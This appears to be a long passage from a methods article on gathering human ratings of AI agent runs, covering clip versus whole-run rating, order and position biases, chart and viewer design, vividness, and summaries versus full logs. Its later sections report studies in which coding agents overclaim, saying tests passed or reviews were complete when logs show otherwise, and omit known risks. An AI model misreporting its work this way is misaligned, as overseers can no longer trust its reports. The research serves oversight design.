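A label for a whole run leaves the developer with a credit assignment problem, working out which steps were responsible for the label. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) estimates a score for each trajectory from people's comparisons. It then divides each score equally among the trajectory's steps, since there is no advance information about which ones mattered. The method sorts steps into kinds and gives each kind the average of the shares that its steps received.

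Suppose one run of ten steps scores 10 and another scores 0. The agent runs a test in two steps of the good run and in none of the bad run. Dividing each run's score equally among its steps gives 1 to each step in the good run and 0 to each step in the bad run. Running a test therefore averages 1. The other kind of step appears eight times in the good run and ten times in the bad one, so it averages 8/18, or about 0.44. Tests get the higher value because they appear only in the good run.

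But if the good run had contained two cheerful progress notes instead of two tests, the notes would also have been worth 1. Correcting this mistake would take more runs, in which notes appear without success. Clips can correct it with fewer labels, because a rater can compare a clip that contains a note with one that contains a test.

Clips lose context. Suppose nine of ten features in the booking system work when the agent starts. The agent breaks two of them, restores both and then repairs the original fault, so the number of working features goes 9, 7, 9, 10. A clip of the first part shows a loss of two features. A clip of the rest shows a gain of three, although two of these only undo the agent's damage.

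If raters judged each clip by its net change, the two ratings would add up to the correct total of +1. That works only if both clips enter the training data. If the collector samples only the second clip, the agent gets three points of credit for one point of progress. A rater who sees the second clip alone can't know that the agent caused the damage. Clips that stop early also make raters guess what happens next, as in the corridor example.

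It is better to rate whole runs when the feedback is about the final result or how the parts fit together, provided a rater can take in a run of that length. Clips are better when a developer wants to know which actions help. For long agent runs, a sensible compromise is to cut at the ends of subtasks and add a short, neutral note on the task, the state of the system at the start of the clip and any damage the agent has already caused. These notes have to follow the same rule for every run, or they will become another source of bias.

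The collector should choose a rule for cutting the runs before looking at them, then pick clips at random from every part of the runs. Picking only dramatic moments would leave the developer with little information about routine work. Clips should vary in length so that the developer can use comparisons to estimate the value of an extra step. The collector should record each clip's start, end and length, and the length of the run it came from.

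It also helps to have separate raters judge a sample of the same runs whole. If the total clip scores clearly favour one run but the whole-run raters prefer the other, the clips have probably left out something important. The whole-run raters could also be reacting to the trend or the ending, so the collector should read some of these cases before deciding which verdicts to trust.

### First impressions and last pieces of evidence

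Raters often see evidence besides the run itself, such as test results, a reviewer's notes or a customer's complaint, and someone has to decide what order to show it in. A primacy effect occurs when early evidence has more influence than later evidence, and a recency effect is the reverse.

Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, published in 1992, explains how both can occur. People start with a belief and adjust it as evidence arrives. In a simple version, belief runs from 0 to 1 and each piece of evidence has a strength s between 0 and 1:

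after good evidence: new belief = old belief + s × (1 − old belief)

after bad evidence: new belief = old belief − s × old belief

Supporting evidence moves a person's belief part of the way to certainty. Opposing evidence removes a share of the belief they already hold, so it lowers belief most in someone who is nearly convinced.

Suppose a rater starts with a belief of 0.5 that the booking repair is sound, then sees a passing test and a customer complaint, each with a strength of 0.5.

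| Order | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|
| Test, then complaint | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Complaint, then test | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The same evidence makes the rater doubtful in one case and fairly confident in the other. Under the standard rules of probability, two independent pieces of evidence that are equally strong but opposite would cancel out in either order and leave the rater at 0.5.

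This is a recency effect, and it arises because the rater updates after every item. The model predicts primacy when people take in a short, simple set of evidence before they answer, because they tend to start from the first item and make a single adjustment for everything else. Long series also favour primacy, because people pay less attention to each new item as the evidence accumulates. Complex material encourages people to update as they go, which favours recency. An agent's run is usually long and complex, so the model does not give a clear prediction for it.

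Experiments on sensations suggest that late moments matter most, but earlier ones matter too. Ariely found that people's judgements of pain depended mainly on its final intensity and its trend during the second half. In Ariely and Zauberman's experiments, judgements differed more between patterns that rose or fell throughout than between patterns that changed direction halfway, so the first half also had an effect.

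When pieces of evidence make sense in any order, the collector should randomise the order across raters and record which one each rater saw. Some evidence needs a fixed order, for example when a complaint refers to a test result. Using that order for every run avoids favouring one agent by design, although it can still shift the scores. The collector also has to decide whether raters give their opinions after each item or only at the end, and keep to that choice, because switching could reverse the effect of order.

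Earlier runs can also affect the next judgement. An ordinary run may look good after a disastrous one. Loewenstein and Prelec's weekend study used a partial remedy, in which people looked through all 30 sequences and picked the best and the worst before rating the rest. This fixed the ends of the scale. Some people got the sequences in one order and others in the reverse. Raters of agents could begin with a few practice runs that cover the range of quality, then see the real ones in random order. Recording each run's place in the session makes it possible to check for contrast and fatigue.

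### Which run comes first

In a comparison, one run has to come first or appear on the left. If raters tend to favour that position, the developer can add a term b to the logistic formula:

P(first run preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(first) − R(second) + b)))

A positive b favours the first run and a negative b favours the second. If b were 0.4, raters would pick the first of two equally good runs 60% of the time. If the collector always put the new agent first, it would seem 0.4 points better than an equally good old agent. More data collected in the same order would not reveal the mistake, because the effect of being new could not be separated from the effect of being first.

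Random order solves this problem on average but does not correct individual labels. Suppose one run is better by one point. Without any position effect, raters would pick it 73% of the time. With b at 0.4, they pick it 80% of the time when it comes first and 65% when it comes second. The average is still about 72%, so the ranking of the agents does not change, but many single comparisons have the wrong winner. If the collector records the position of each run, the developer can estimate b and allow for it. The same precaution applies to automated judges, which can also favour a position.

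### Videos together or one after the other

Someone collecting feedback on videos of two runs can play them together or one after the other. Playing them together makes differences easy to spot if the runs are short and go through the same stages. With longer runs, a rater who is reading an error message in one video may miss a deletion in the other. Longer runs also get out of step, so that one agent is testing its repair while the other is still looking for the fault.

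Another problem is that the shorter run's final screen stays visible for longer. If its video stops on a screen full of passing tests while the other continues for five minutes, the rater has five extra minutes to look at that success. The player could blank each window when its run ends, then show both final screens for the same length of time.

When raters watch videos of two runs one after the other, they can concentrate on one run at a time, but they have to remember the first while watching the second. They also judge the second run against the first, and the end of the second is freshest in their memory when they are asked to compare the two. If they wrote short notes on each run before comparing them, they would have less to remember. But this would split the judgement into parts, and raters might end up comparing their notes instead of the runs.

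Moher and Koehler's experiments are only indirect evidence here, because participants decided on each gamble separately instead of choosing the best one. Still, showing three gambles per screen instead of one changed decisions when the gambles were identical and had no general effect when they varied. The display could therefore matter more for some kinds of agent task than for others.

Playing two clips at once is reasonable when they are short and go through the same stages. For long runs, it is safer to show one after the other, then open both records side by side, lined up by subtask instead of clock time, so that raters can check details before they choose. The collector should use one method throughout a data set, and randomise which run comes first and which side it appears on. Viewing times and replays are also worth keeping, since a rater who watched one run twice and skipped half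 of the other did not give them equal attention.

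## Choosing the display: lists, graphs, trace viewers and vivid detail

The same run can appear on a rater's screen as a column of scores, a bar chart, a map of coloured boxes or a video. Even a small change of layout can affect how people use information. In 1977 Russo found that supermarket customers saved about 2% on their purchases when the shop put its unit prices in one list, which made them easier to compare than the same prices on separate tags under each product. Liersch and McKenzie, who describe this study, suspected that people judge a painful episode in a similar way, using whatever calculation the display makes easiest.

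### Numbers, boxes and bars

In their first experiment, whose number-list results came up earlier, 113 students judged 36 uncomfortable episodes from 0 (not bad at all) to 100 (extremely bad). The 24 main episodes reused Varey and Kahneman's series of discomfort ratings, which lasted 15, 25 or 35 minutes. One group saw the ratings as a column of numbers, and another saw them as bars in a frame with room for ten, so a 15-minute episode filled three of the ten places.

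The empty places might have made a difference simply by reminding people that some episodes last longer than others. To check this, the researchers gave a third group the column of numbers inside ten outlined boxes, so that a 15-minute episode also left seven boxes empty. This group neglected length about as much as the group with the plain list. Across the two list groups, the average judgement rose only from 45 for the shortest episodes to 48 for the longest. The published averages imply a rise of roughly 12 points for the students who saw bars, still short of the 20 points that adding up the ratings exactly would have produced.

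In a second experiment, 120 students in three groups all saw bars. For two of the groups, the frame ended where the episode did. One of these groups saw frames that were wider for longer episodes. The other saw frames of the same width for every episode, with the bars spread out to fill them. For each student in both experiments, Liersch and McKenzie worked out which rule best explained the judgements.

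| Display | Adding | Averaging | Peak-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: plain number list | 5% | 59% | 19% |
| Experiment 1: number list in ten boxes | 8% | 29% | 58% |
| Experiment 1: bars, room for ten | 37% | 21% | 34% |
| Experiment 2: bars, room for ten | 33% | 28% | 38% |
| Experiment 2: bars, frame grows with the episode | 13% | 44% | 33% |
| Experiment 2: bars, frame cut but equally wide | 18% | 38% | 38% |

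None of the three rules fitted the remaining students. Cutting off the frame made people partly neglect length again. Their average judgement rose from 45 to 50 between the shortest and longest episodes, about half the rise with the uncut frame. Making the frame grow with the episode made little difference, although a growing frame makes length easy to see.

The bars did not stop people from relying on peaks and endings. In every group that saw them, the peak-end rule still best described about a third of the students or more. The ten boxes left the neglect of length almost unchanged, but the peak-end rule best described 22 of the 38 students who saw the boxes, compared with 7 of the 37 who saw the plain list. Liersch and McKenzie think this was probably random variation, though the gap is large for chance alone. If it is real, adding empty boxes can change how people combine the same numbers.

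### How much of the frame is full

Students who looked at bars seem to have judged how much of the frame was full. With ratings that go up to 10, that share is

share of the frame filled = (sum of the ratings) / (10 × number of places in the frame)

If every frame has ten places, the denominator of this fraction is always 100, so a fuller frame means a larger sum. If each frame has only as many places as the episode has ratings, the fraction is the average rating divided by 10, so a fuller frame means a higher average.

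| Episode | Frame with ten places | Frame cut to fit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes: {2, 5, 8} | 15% full | 50% full |
| 35 minutes: {2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8} | 35% full | 50% full |

The longer drill session fills more of the ten-place frame than the shorter one (19% against 15%) but less of the fitted frame (47.5% against 50%), so their ranking reverses.

In a third experiment, Liersch and McKenzie tested whether some calculations are easier with some displays. They showed 94 students each episode for one second and gave them two seconds to write down an estimate. Students found averaging easier and more natural than adding, with both bars and lists. But those who had to estimate the filled share of a chart found that about as easy as averaging. Bars therefore make it easy to estimate the filled share, which gives the same ranking as adding when the frame is fixed, but they don't make adding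 itself easier.

The bars did not make people more careful either. After the first experiment, 89% of those who had seen bars and 84% of those who had seen lists said they had judged by eye instead of calculating.

This matters to a collector who charts an agent's work because charting software usually fits the axis to the data. For example, one run might lose five minutes in each of four stages, and another might lose five minutes in each of eight. If each chart is fitted to its own run, the two look equally full, although the first run lost 20 minutes and the second lost 40. If both charts have room for eight stages, the first is only half full.

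A shared frame suits a collector who wants raters to take length into account. If the collector already deducts points for time automatically, fitted frames are better, because raters who react to a fuller chart in a shared frame will penalise slow runs a second time. Either way, the vertical scale has to be the same for every run.

These experiments used at most ten ratings of one kind of discomfort. A run with a hundred steps of different kinds is much harder to take in at a glance, and no one has tested whether raters would judge such a run by how full its chart looks. A chart also needs a score for every step, and few runs include those scores.

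### Three viewers for agent runs

Raters more often work with a viewer, a program that arranges the log so that people can navigate it. Three recent viewers present the same kind of record in different ways.

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a program for watching and redirecting agents that run for hours. The program shows each run in several tabs. An activity feed separates the agent's reasoning from its tool use, a timeline shows how long the agent spent on each task, a console shows commands and code, and a debug log records each call to the language model. Each tab leaves out much of what the others contain. A rater who looks only at the timeline might see that the agent spent twenty minutes on testing, but not whether the tests were any good.

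Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *Atlas*, a viewer for scientific research by agents. They first interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers, all of whom had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why. Atlas therefore draws the run as a tree with the research goal at its root. Each node is one turn of the agent's work, and the branches show which directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out. On the same canvas, people can also view the papers, hypotheses, experiments and findings in six ways, including a table, a timeline and a dependency graph.

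The tree makes large choices easy to see, but a choice that the agent never recorded as a choice may not appear as a branch. One interviewee found by accident that an agent had written a sampling limit of 20 into an experiment that needed 2,000. An otherwise sensible node could contain an error like that. Two people who later used Atlas for about a week looked for the reasoning behind branching decisions but found only the path the agent had taken.

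The viewer by Jyu and colleagues turns an average log of 35,664 lines into about 35 nodes and colours each one by purpose (finding the fault, changing the code or checking the change). Most of the reduction comes from hiding the full text of each step until the reader clicks to see it. The viewer also merges repeated actions into a single node, but this accounts for only a small part of the reduction, about 15% of the nodes on average.

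Some of what a graph leaves out of a log was never informative. Jyu and colleagues collected logs from two agent programs, SWE-agent and OpenHands, that used the same language model on the same set of software faults. The SWE-agent logs averaged 144,587 lines and the OpenHands logs 2,004, but their graphs had 46 and 60 nodes, respectively. A rater who judged effort by the length of the raw log would think SWE-agent had worked about 70 times as much as OpenHands, when most of that difference came from how the programs keep their records.

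Merging can also hide how much time an agent wasted. If an agent runs the same failing test twenty times, the graph can show one node with twenty tabs. The loop is easier to spot than in a log, but the node takes up no more space than one for a single successful test, however long the repeats took. A collector who wants raters to notice wasted time should label the node with the number of repeats and the minutes they took.

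The graph also draws attention to how much the agent wrote before each action, which it shows by the size of an arrowhead. Jyu and colleagues themselves found that this length is a poor guide to how complex the reasoning was, since agents sometimes wrote at length before trivial actions. A rater who takes large arrowheads as a sign of care could reward wordiness.

### Finding a fact and reaching a verdict

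All three teams tested their viewers on people, and all three got encouraging results.

| Viewer | People | Task | With the viewer | With the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGUI | 8 | Answer 14 or 15 questions about a run | 93% correct, 90 seconds each | 80% correct, 145 seconds each |
| Graphectory Viewer | 5 | Find runs with five listed features in ten minutes | 84% correct | 8% correct |
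| Atlas | 14 | Review a run for 20 minutes, then rate how clear its decisions were | Median rating 6.0 | Median rating 3.8 |

The AgentGUI experiment was careful for its size. Each person used both AgentGUI and an existing dashboard, on runs from different tasks, and half started with each. AgentGUI's advantage in speed is more certain than its advantage in accuracy, because one person got only 50% of the answers right with the dashboard. Without that session, the dashboard's average would have been about 84%. The questions also came with guidance on where to look, whereas raters doing real grading aren't told which tab contains the mistake.

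The huge gap in favour of Graphectory Viewer is weaker evidence than it seems, because everyone used the older command-line viewer first and had already practised the tasks when they reached the graph. The tasks also favoured a visual display. For example, one was to find a run containing a thought of more than 700 characters, and the graph marks long thoughts with large arrowheads. Jyu and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

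Atlas and its alternative both gave people the complete record, including the directions that the agent had ruled out. In the alternative, those directions were scattered through a long chat transcript, and people often failed to find them. As in the comparison of lists and bars, having the information on the screen was not enough for people to use it.

However, this experiment measured only participants' opinions. They said they understood the agent's decisions better and found the work less demanding, but Suh and colleagues state that the results do not establish better checking or better research. Some participants found the two displays about equally useful for deciding whether the findings addressed the research goal, which is the question closest to the verdict a rater has to give.

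None of the three experiments asked people which of two runs was better, or compared their verdicts with a trusted answer. Finding facts quickly should help raters, because they can't weigh a mistake they haven't seen. During the week-long trial of Atlas, one person learned from the tree that an agent had failed to fetch its dataset, after the chat summary had suggested that the experiment ran successfully. But a rater can understand a run and still weigh it unfairly. Two raters may both know that an agent broke a feature at step 30 and repaired it at step 50, yet disagree about how much this matters because one saw a large red node and the other saw a line of text. A good viewer could even strengthen a bias, if it helps raters find striking moments faster than important ones.

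If raters can choose between views, some of their disagreements about a run will also come from differences between the views. People who used Atlas disagreed about which view was best. One relied on clusters and tables to see what the agent had read, and another on the graph to see how the results fitted together. A third trusted the table but could not tell how the program had formed its clusters. A choice of views still suits researchers exploring their own results.

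Collectors should therefore show both runs of a pair in the same viewer, opening on the same view, and log what each rater opens. How the viewer produces its labels also matters. Jyu and colleagues use rules that take context into account, so the same test command can get different labels at different points in a run. Collectors should check a sample of labels against the raw log whatever the method, because a wrong label misleads every rater in the same way, so adding more raters will not reveal it.

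### What counts as vivid

Traces also differ in how striking they are. One agent's failure may leave a screenshot of a broken page, while another's leaves a number in a log. Psychologists call the first kind of information vivid and the second pallid. According to a widely used definition by Nisbett and Ross, vivid information is "likely to attract and hold our attention and to excite the imagination" because it is emotionally interesting, concrete and easy to picture, or close to us in time, space or the senses.

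The evidence that vivid information has more influence has never been clear, although most people would guess that it does. In 1982 Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory experiments and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all". They blamed the mixed results mainly on the many ways researchers had defined and produced vividness.

Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants in total. Each experiment compared a vivid message with a pallid one, for example a photograph with a scientific diagram or a personal story with neutral information. On average, the vivid messages had more influence on people's attitudes (d = .31) and on what they intended to do (d = .39). The statistic d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. On the usual statistical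 assumptions, d = .31 means that a randomly chosen person who got the vivid message would have a more favourable attitude than a randomly chosen person who got the pallid one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect.

Without the experiments that had extreme results, the effects fall to .17 and .22, and the 59% falls to about 55%. There are reasons to take these smaller figures more seriously. Blondé and Girandola's plot of each experiment's effect size against its precision was lopsided, which can happen when unsuccessful experiments go unpublished. They consider this bias unlikely because a formal test for it was not significant, but the result was close to significant (p = .07 for attitudes and .09 for intentions). They also had to leave out experiments that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages, and this omission would tend to make the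 combined effect look larger.

The average also combines very different results. In some experiments, vivid material made a message less persuasive. People who heard a concrete recorded editorial agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract version, perhaps because the details distracted them from the argument. In two other experiments, people thought a vivid message was more persuasive, although it changed their own attitudes no more than a less vivid one did. So someone collecting feedback can't rely on asking raters whether a screenshot influenced them.

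Memory may explain some of the variation. Vividness had a larger effect in experiments where people remembered more of the message, though only eight experiments on attitudes and four on intentions measured memory. One experiment found an effect only after a delay. If the same applies to judgements of agents, a striking failure could affect a rater who gives a verdict the next day more than one who judges while looking at the record.

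Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, argued from a series of experiments that vividness should improve people's opinions when the available information is favourable and worsen them when it is unfavourable. On this account, people would judge an agent more favourably for its successes and more harshly for its failures if it left screenshots of everything than if it left only text.

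### A victim with a name

The best-known claim of this kind is that people give more to charity for one identified victim than for an unidentified victim or a group with the same need. *The Critical Link Between Tangibility and Generosity* reports that people offered over 75% more in a hypothetical appeal when they knew a sick child's name and age and saw a picture. In another experiment, with real money, people gave 60% more to an identified victim.

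Large replications have not supported this. In one of the best-known papers on the subject, *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) compared gifts to identified victims with gifts to victims described by statistics. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) repeated the work in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* and found that identification explained none of the variation in donations, with a margin of error that reached 0.3% at most. In another replication, based on earlier work by Kogut and Ritov, researchers asked 1,835 Americans about a hypothetical gift to sick children. Names, ages and photographs made no difference either.

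Maier and colleagues also reanalysed 41 earlier results, which had shown a weak average effect (a correlation of .05). The estimate fell to .002 after they allowed for unpublished failures. This reanalysis is less secure than the new replications, which don't depend on the statistical method behind such estimates. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the method can pull estimates towards zero, so a figure near zero does not by itself show that there is no effect.

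A named customer in a log therefore may not sway raters strongly. However, the replications concern donations, and no participant had to judge which of two pieces of work was better. Describing affected customers the same way in every trace takes little effort, and replacing names with numbers also protects their privacy.

### Screenshots, video and dramatic errors

No one has tested how much pictures and dramatic failures affect people who grade agents. The persuasion experiments suggest that vividness has a small effect on average, but it could matter more in a long trace, where raters have to choose where to look. Someone who reads a single short message will probably see all of it, whereas a picture or a block of red text in a trace can draw a rater's attention away from the rest.

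Software errors are likely to distort people's judgements, because the amount of text an error produces has little to do with how serious it is. Suppose the booking agent fails to connect to a database and the screen fills with two hundred lines of red text. This looks like a disaster, but the agent tries again, the connection works, and no harm is done. Later, the agent changes a setting so that its final test covers 20 reservations instead of 2,000. That change appears as one ordinary line, even though it makes the passing test very weak evidence that the agent's work is correct.

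A collector can shorten every error message to the same short length, with the rest behind a click, and add a note on what happened next, such as the same command succeeding a moment later. These notes should stick to facts that a program can check, because anyone who labels errors as minor or severe is making part of the rater's judgement. For faults that produce no error message, the viewer could list every change to a test or a setting in one place, whether or not it caused an error.

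An event with serious consequences, such as an agent deleting a customer's records, should still stand out in a trace. A display that makes it look like any other command also misleads the rater. The aim is to match each event's prominence to its consequences, as far as the collector can with a rule that applies to every run.

Screenshots have the same benefit and drawback. A picture may be the only good evidence that the buttons on a web page overlap. But an agent that works through a browser leaves many pictures, while one that types commands leaves none, so anyone comparing them is partly comparing pictures with text. The collector can reduce this difference by taking its own screenshots of the finished booking page after both runs, showing the same pages at the same size. If the agent chooses the pictures, it can show only its best work, and training on the resulting verdicts would reward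 it for doing so.

There is slightly more reason to be careful with video. In *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication*, Shen, Sheer and Li combined 25 studies of stories in health messages and found a very small overall effect (a correlation of .063). The effect was statistically significant for audio and video stories but not for printed ones. This doesn't prove that video is more persuasive than print, because two nearly equal effects can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. The finding also may not apply to videos of an agent's screen, which aren't stories told to persuade.

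The timing of a video may matter more than its vividness. In a log, a four-minute command and a half-second command each take up one line. In a video at normal speed, the rater spends four minutes watching software install and can easily miss a folder being deleted in half a second. Video could therefore make raters more aware of how long a run took but more likely to overlook brief, serious actions. Most collectors will want to speed up the waiting, which changes how long the run seems. They should use the same rule for every run, show the true elapsed time on screen, and pause or slow the video at any action that changes or deletes files.

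## Showing a summary in place of the full record

Most log viewers rearrange a log but still let raters open its full text with one click. A rater who gets only a summary depends on whoever wrote it to pick out what matters.

Suppose the booking agent ends its run with a short message in which it reports that it found the fault in the date code, repaired it and confirmed that related features still work, and that all tests pass. Every statement is true, but the message leaves out the hour the agent spent on a wrong theory and is mostly about the last few minutes. It describes the two features that the agent broke and restored as features that "still work", which makes the agent's repair of its own damage look like a precaution. The message also ends with the passing tests, which may affect the verdict more than what came before.

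Reading the full log afterwards may not undo the impression left by a summary. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) showed 278 people four products from Amazon. For each product, they read the description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and some actual reviews, in either order, and rated the product after each step. The researchers had reversed the message of some summaries, so the summaries sometimes conflicted with the reviews.

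Whichever source people saw first anchored their judgement. Summaries had more influence when they came before the reviews, while reviews had about the same influence in either position. People said the reviews helped them more, but they often underestimated how much the summaries affected them. Reviews are short and easy to read, whereas an agent's log can be long, so raters who see a summary of the log first might be less likely to correct their first impression.

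### How much a reader can recover

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a reader can learn from an agent's reports alone. Agents worked on 37 software bugs in four stages: investigating, repairing, testing and assessing the remaining risks. After each stage, a language model wrote questions about facts in the full record, such as which attempts had failed. A model then tried to answer the questions using different versions of the record.

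| What the reader had | Average length in characters | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A structured summary | 3,015 | 45.2% |
| The agent's reports | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| The full record | not reported | 92.7% |

The agents could supply the missing facts when asked, answering 93.6% of the questions correctly. Even for 30 repairs that passed hidden tests, a reader could answer 57% of the questions from the reports, compared with 92% from the full record.

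In one case, an agent found that its fix could cause a server error for some users who changed their password and then opened the site on another device. The agent did not convey this risk in its reports.

The questions were drawn from the full record, so readers given that version were bound to do best, and a supervisor wouldn't need every fact the questions covered. But the gap was almost as large on the 125 questions that two models independently judged relevant to supervision (55% with the summary, 91% with the full record). The readers were models, and a tired person might recover fewer of the facts.

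Two people examined a sample of the missing facts and found that the reports had mentioned more than half of them, weighted by their share of the gap, but in too little detail to answer the question. Adding a bare mention made no measurable difference to accuracy. Adding evidence improved accuracy by 19 points over a bare mention, although Xu and colleagues chose that evidence knowing the right answers. A useful summary therefore has to include what a test covered and its result, as well as the fact that the agent ran it.

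### What agents write about their own work

The cheapest summary is the agent's self-report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these reports with the logs of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents for real work. They measured the share of actions that each report left out:

omission = 1 − (actions matched to a claim in the report) / (all actions in the log)

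If the booking agent takes 20 actions and its report contains three claims, each matched to a different action, its omission is 1 − 3/20 = 0.85. The average in the real sessions was 0.906, so reports covered about one action in eleven. The researchers also had a model read only the report and list the kinds of action it implied. On average, these lists scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match with the log, so a reader could recover roughly a fifth of the log from the report.

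Both figures mainly reflect how short the reports are, and even a good short summary would score badly on these measures. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. Each claim could match only one action, even if it summed up a dozen edits, so a report of that length could refer to at most 7% of the log. A reader who correctly listed four actions and nothing else would score only 0.13 on the second measure.

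The order of events in the reports is more revealing. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether a report resembled the agent's stated plan more than its actual work:

drift = (share of the report found in order in the plan) − (share found in order in the log)

Suppose an agent plans to read, edit and test the code. It reads and edits several times but never runs a test, then reports doing all three. All three reported steps appear in the plan but only two appear in the log, so the drift is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

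Across 2,327 sessions, the median drift between an agent's report and the log was zero, but drift grew as agents departed further from their plans (a correlation of .55). When agents departed furthest, their reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan. Part of this correlation could be arithmetic, because drift and departure from the plan are both measured against the same log. Adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report barely weakened the correlation. A rater who relies on self-reports may therefore learn least about a change of plan when the change is large.

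Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how often the log supported the claims in a report, but this part of their method failed its validation. They had a model judge the claims that simple matching rules could not settle. A human coder then judged 99 of these claims without seeing the model's verdicts. The model accepted 67% of them and the coder accepted 36%. Their agreement was poor (a kappa of .185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and in most disagreements the model's verdict favoured the agent. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35% of all claims lacked support.

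Some of the errors were simple. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log showed only searches through test files. Another reported that it had uploaded its changes, but the log contained no upload.

Hand-checked reports give a better idea of how common such claims are. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from the same collection of sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had retracted after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place.

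Reports can also hide that an agent skipped part of its task. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models sets of files to review. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though reading one line counted as opening a file. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review in its final report or did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

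Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), the record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but collectors should probably spend most of their checking time on claims of success. If raters mark down agents for admitting problems without checking the other reports, they penalise the more honest agents.

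### Using another model or a template

A separate model can write the summary from the full log, so that the agent doesn't choose the wording. Xu and colleagues tested such rewrites at about the same total length as the original reports. A reader could answer 75% of questions from the rewrites, compared with 67% from the originals. Telling the model to focus on the kinds of facts that reports usually omit made no further difference.

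The separate model can still make mistakes. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) points out that a model summarising a text can alter, omit or add information, and so change how the text frames its subject. Agent logs are especially hard to summarise accurately because they contain the agent's own commentary. A model that reads "this fixes the problem" halfway through a log may repeat it as fact.

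A template fixes what every summary must cover. In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a model fill in four fields for each run: the goal, the material explored, the edits made and an overview of the path taken. They told the model to describe visible actions and edits without inferring whether the work was correct. They used the summaries to predict agents' test scores, so the results don't show whether the format helps human raters. A template for raters would also need fields for failed attempts, damage the agent undid and checks it never ran. Without them, the summary could leave out the same failures as the agent's own report.

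In another experiment, Xu and colleagues added different summaries to the agents' existing reports and asked about facts that a reader could not infer.

| Summary added to the reports | Median length in characters | Non-inferable facts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 1,573 | 3% |
| Aimed at common gaps, short | 1,461 | 11% |
| Structured | 3,184 | 28% |
| Aimed at common gaps, long | 5,694 | 60% |

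Much of the improvement came with extra length. But the short targeted summary recovered more than the free-form one without being longer, so specifying the content can help when a summary supplements a report. The template is worth having for that use, even though targeting made no difference when the model rewrote whole reports.

### Three studies of people checking an agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use summaries of an agent's work. The three studies used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent browses the web and runs code while showing its plan, actions, screenshots and running summaries. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

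Participants in the first study ran several tasks at once. They found the record long and repetitive, and missed small errors that spoiled the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three people noticed. Another participant believed a log entry showing that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket, when it had added only two.

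The second study tested three shorter displays:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main steps as connected boxes.
- The citation design explained the answer in a short text, with links to screenshots that supported it.
- The specification listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, marked whether the agent had met them, and stated the assumptions behind the answer.

People decided whether finished answers were correct, and could open the full log at any time. The researchers made the displays by hand but followed the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the specification showed it as met.

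| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 judgements out of 23, so the differences are less certain than they look. Each design also had its own tasks, which may have differed in difficulty. Still, the flowchart did worst on wrong answers, and people liked it least. On average, they ranked the full log first, ahead of all three designs, as the display that would best help them check an answer.

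For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the specification. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether each requirement was met, unknown or contradicted. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption led to the relevant text and screenshots in the log. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary display, and half the answers in each set were wrong.

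| Result | Ordinary display | New interface | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time taken to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence after missing an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

The effect size g is d, the statistic used earlier for vivid messages, corrected for small samples. With the new interface, people found errors faster but were barely more accurate, making 37 correct judgements out of 48, up from 35. They were also more confident in their mistake when they missed an error.

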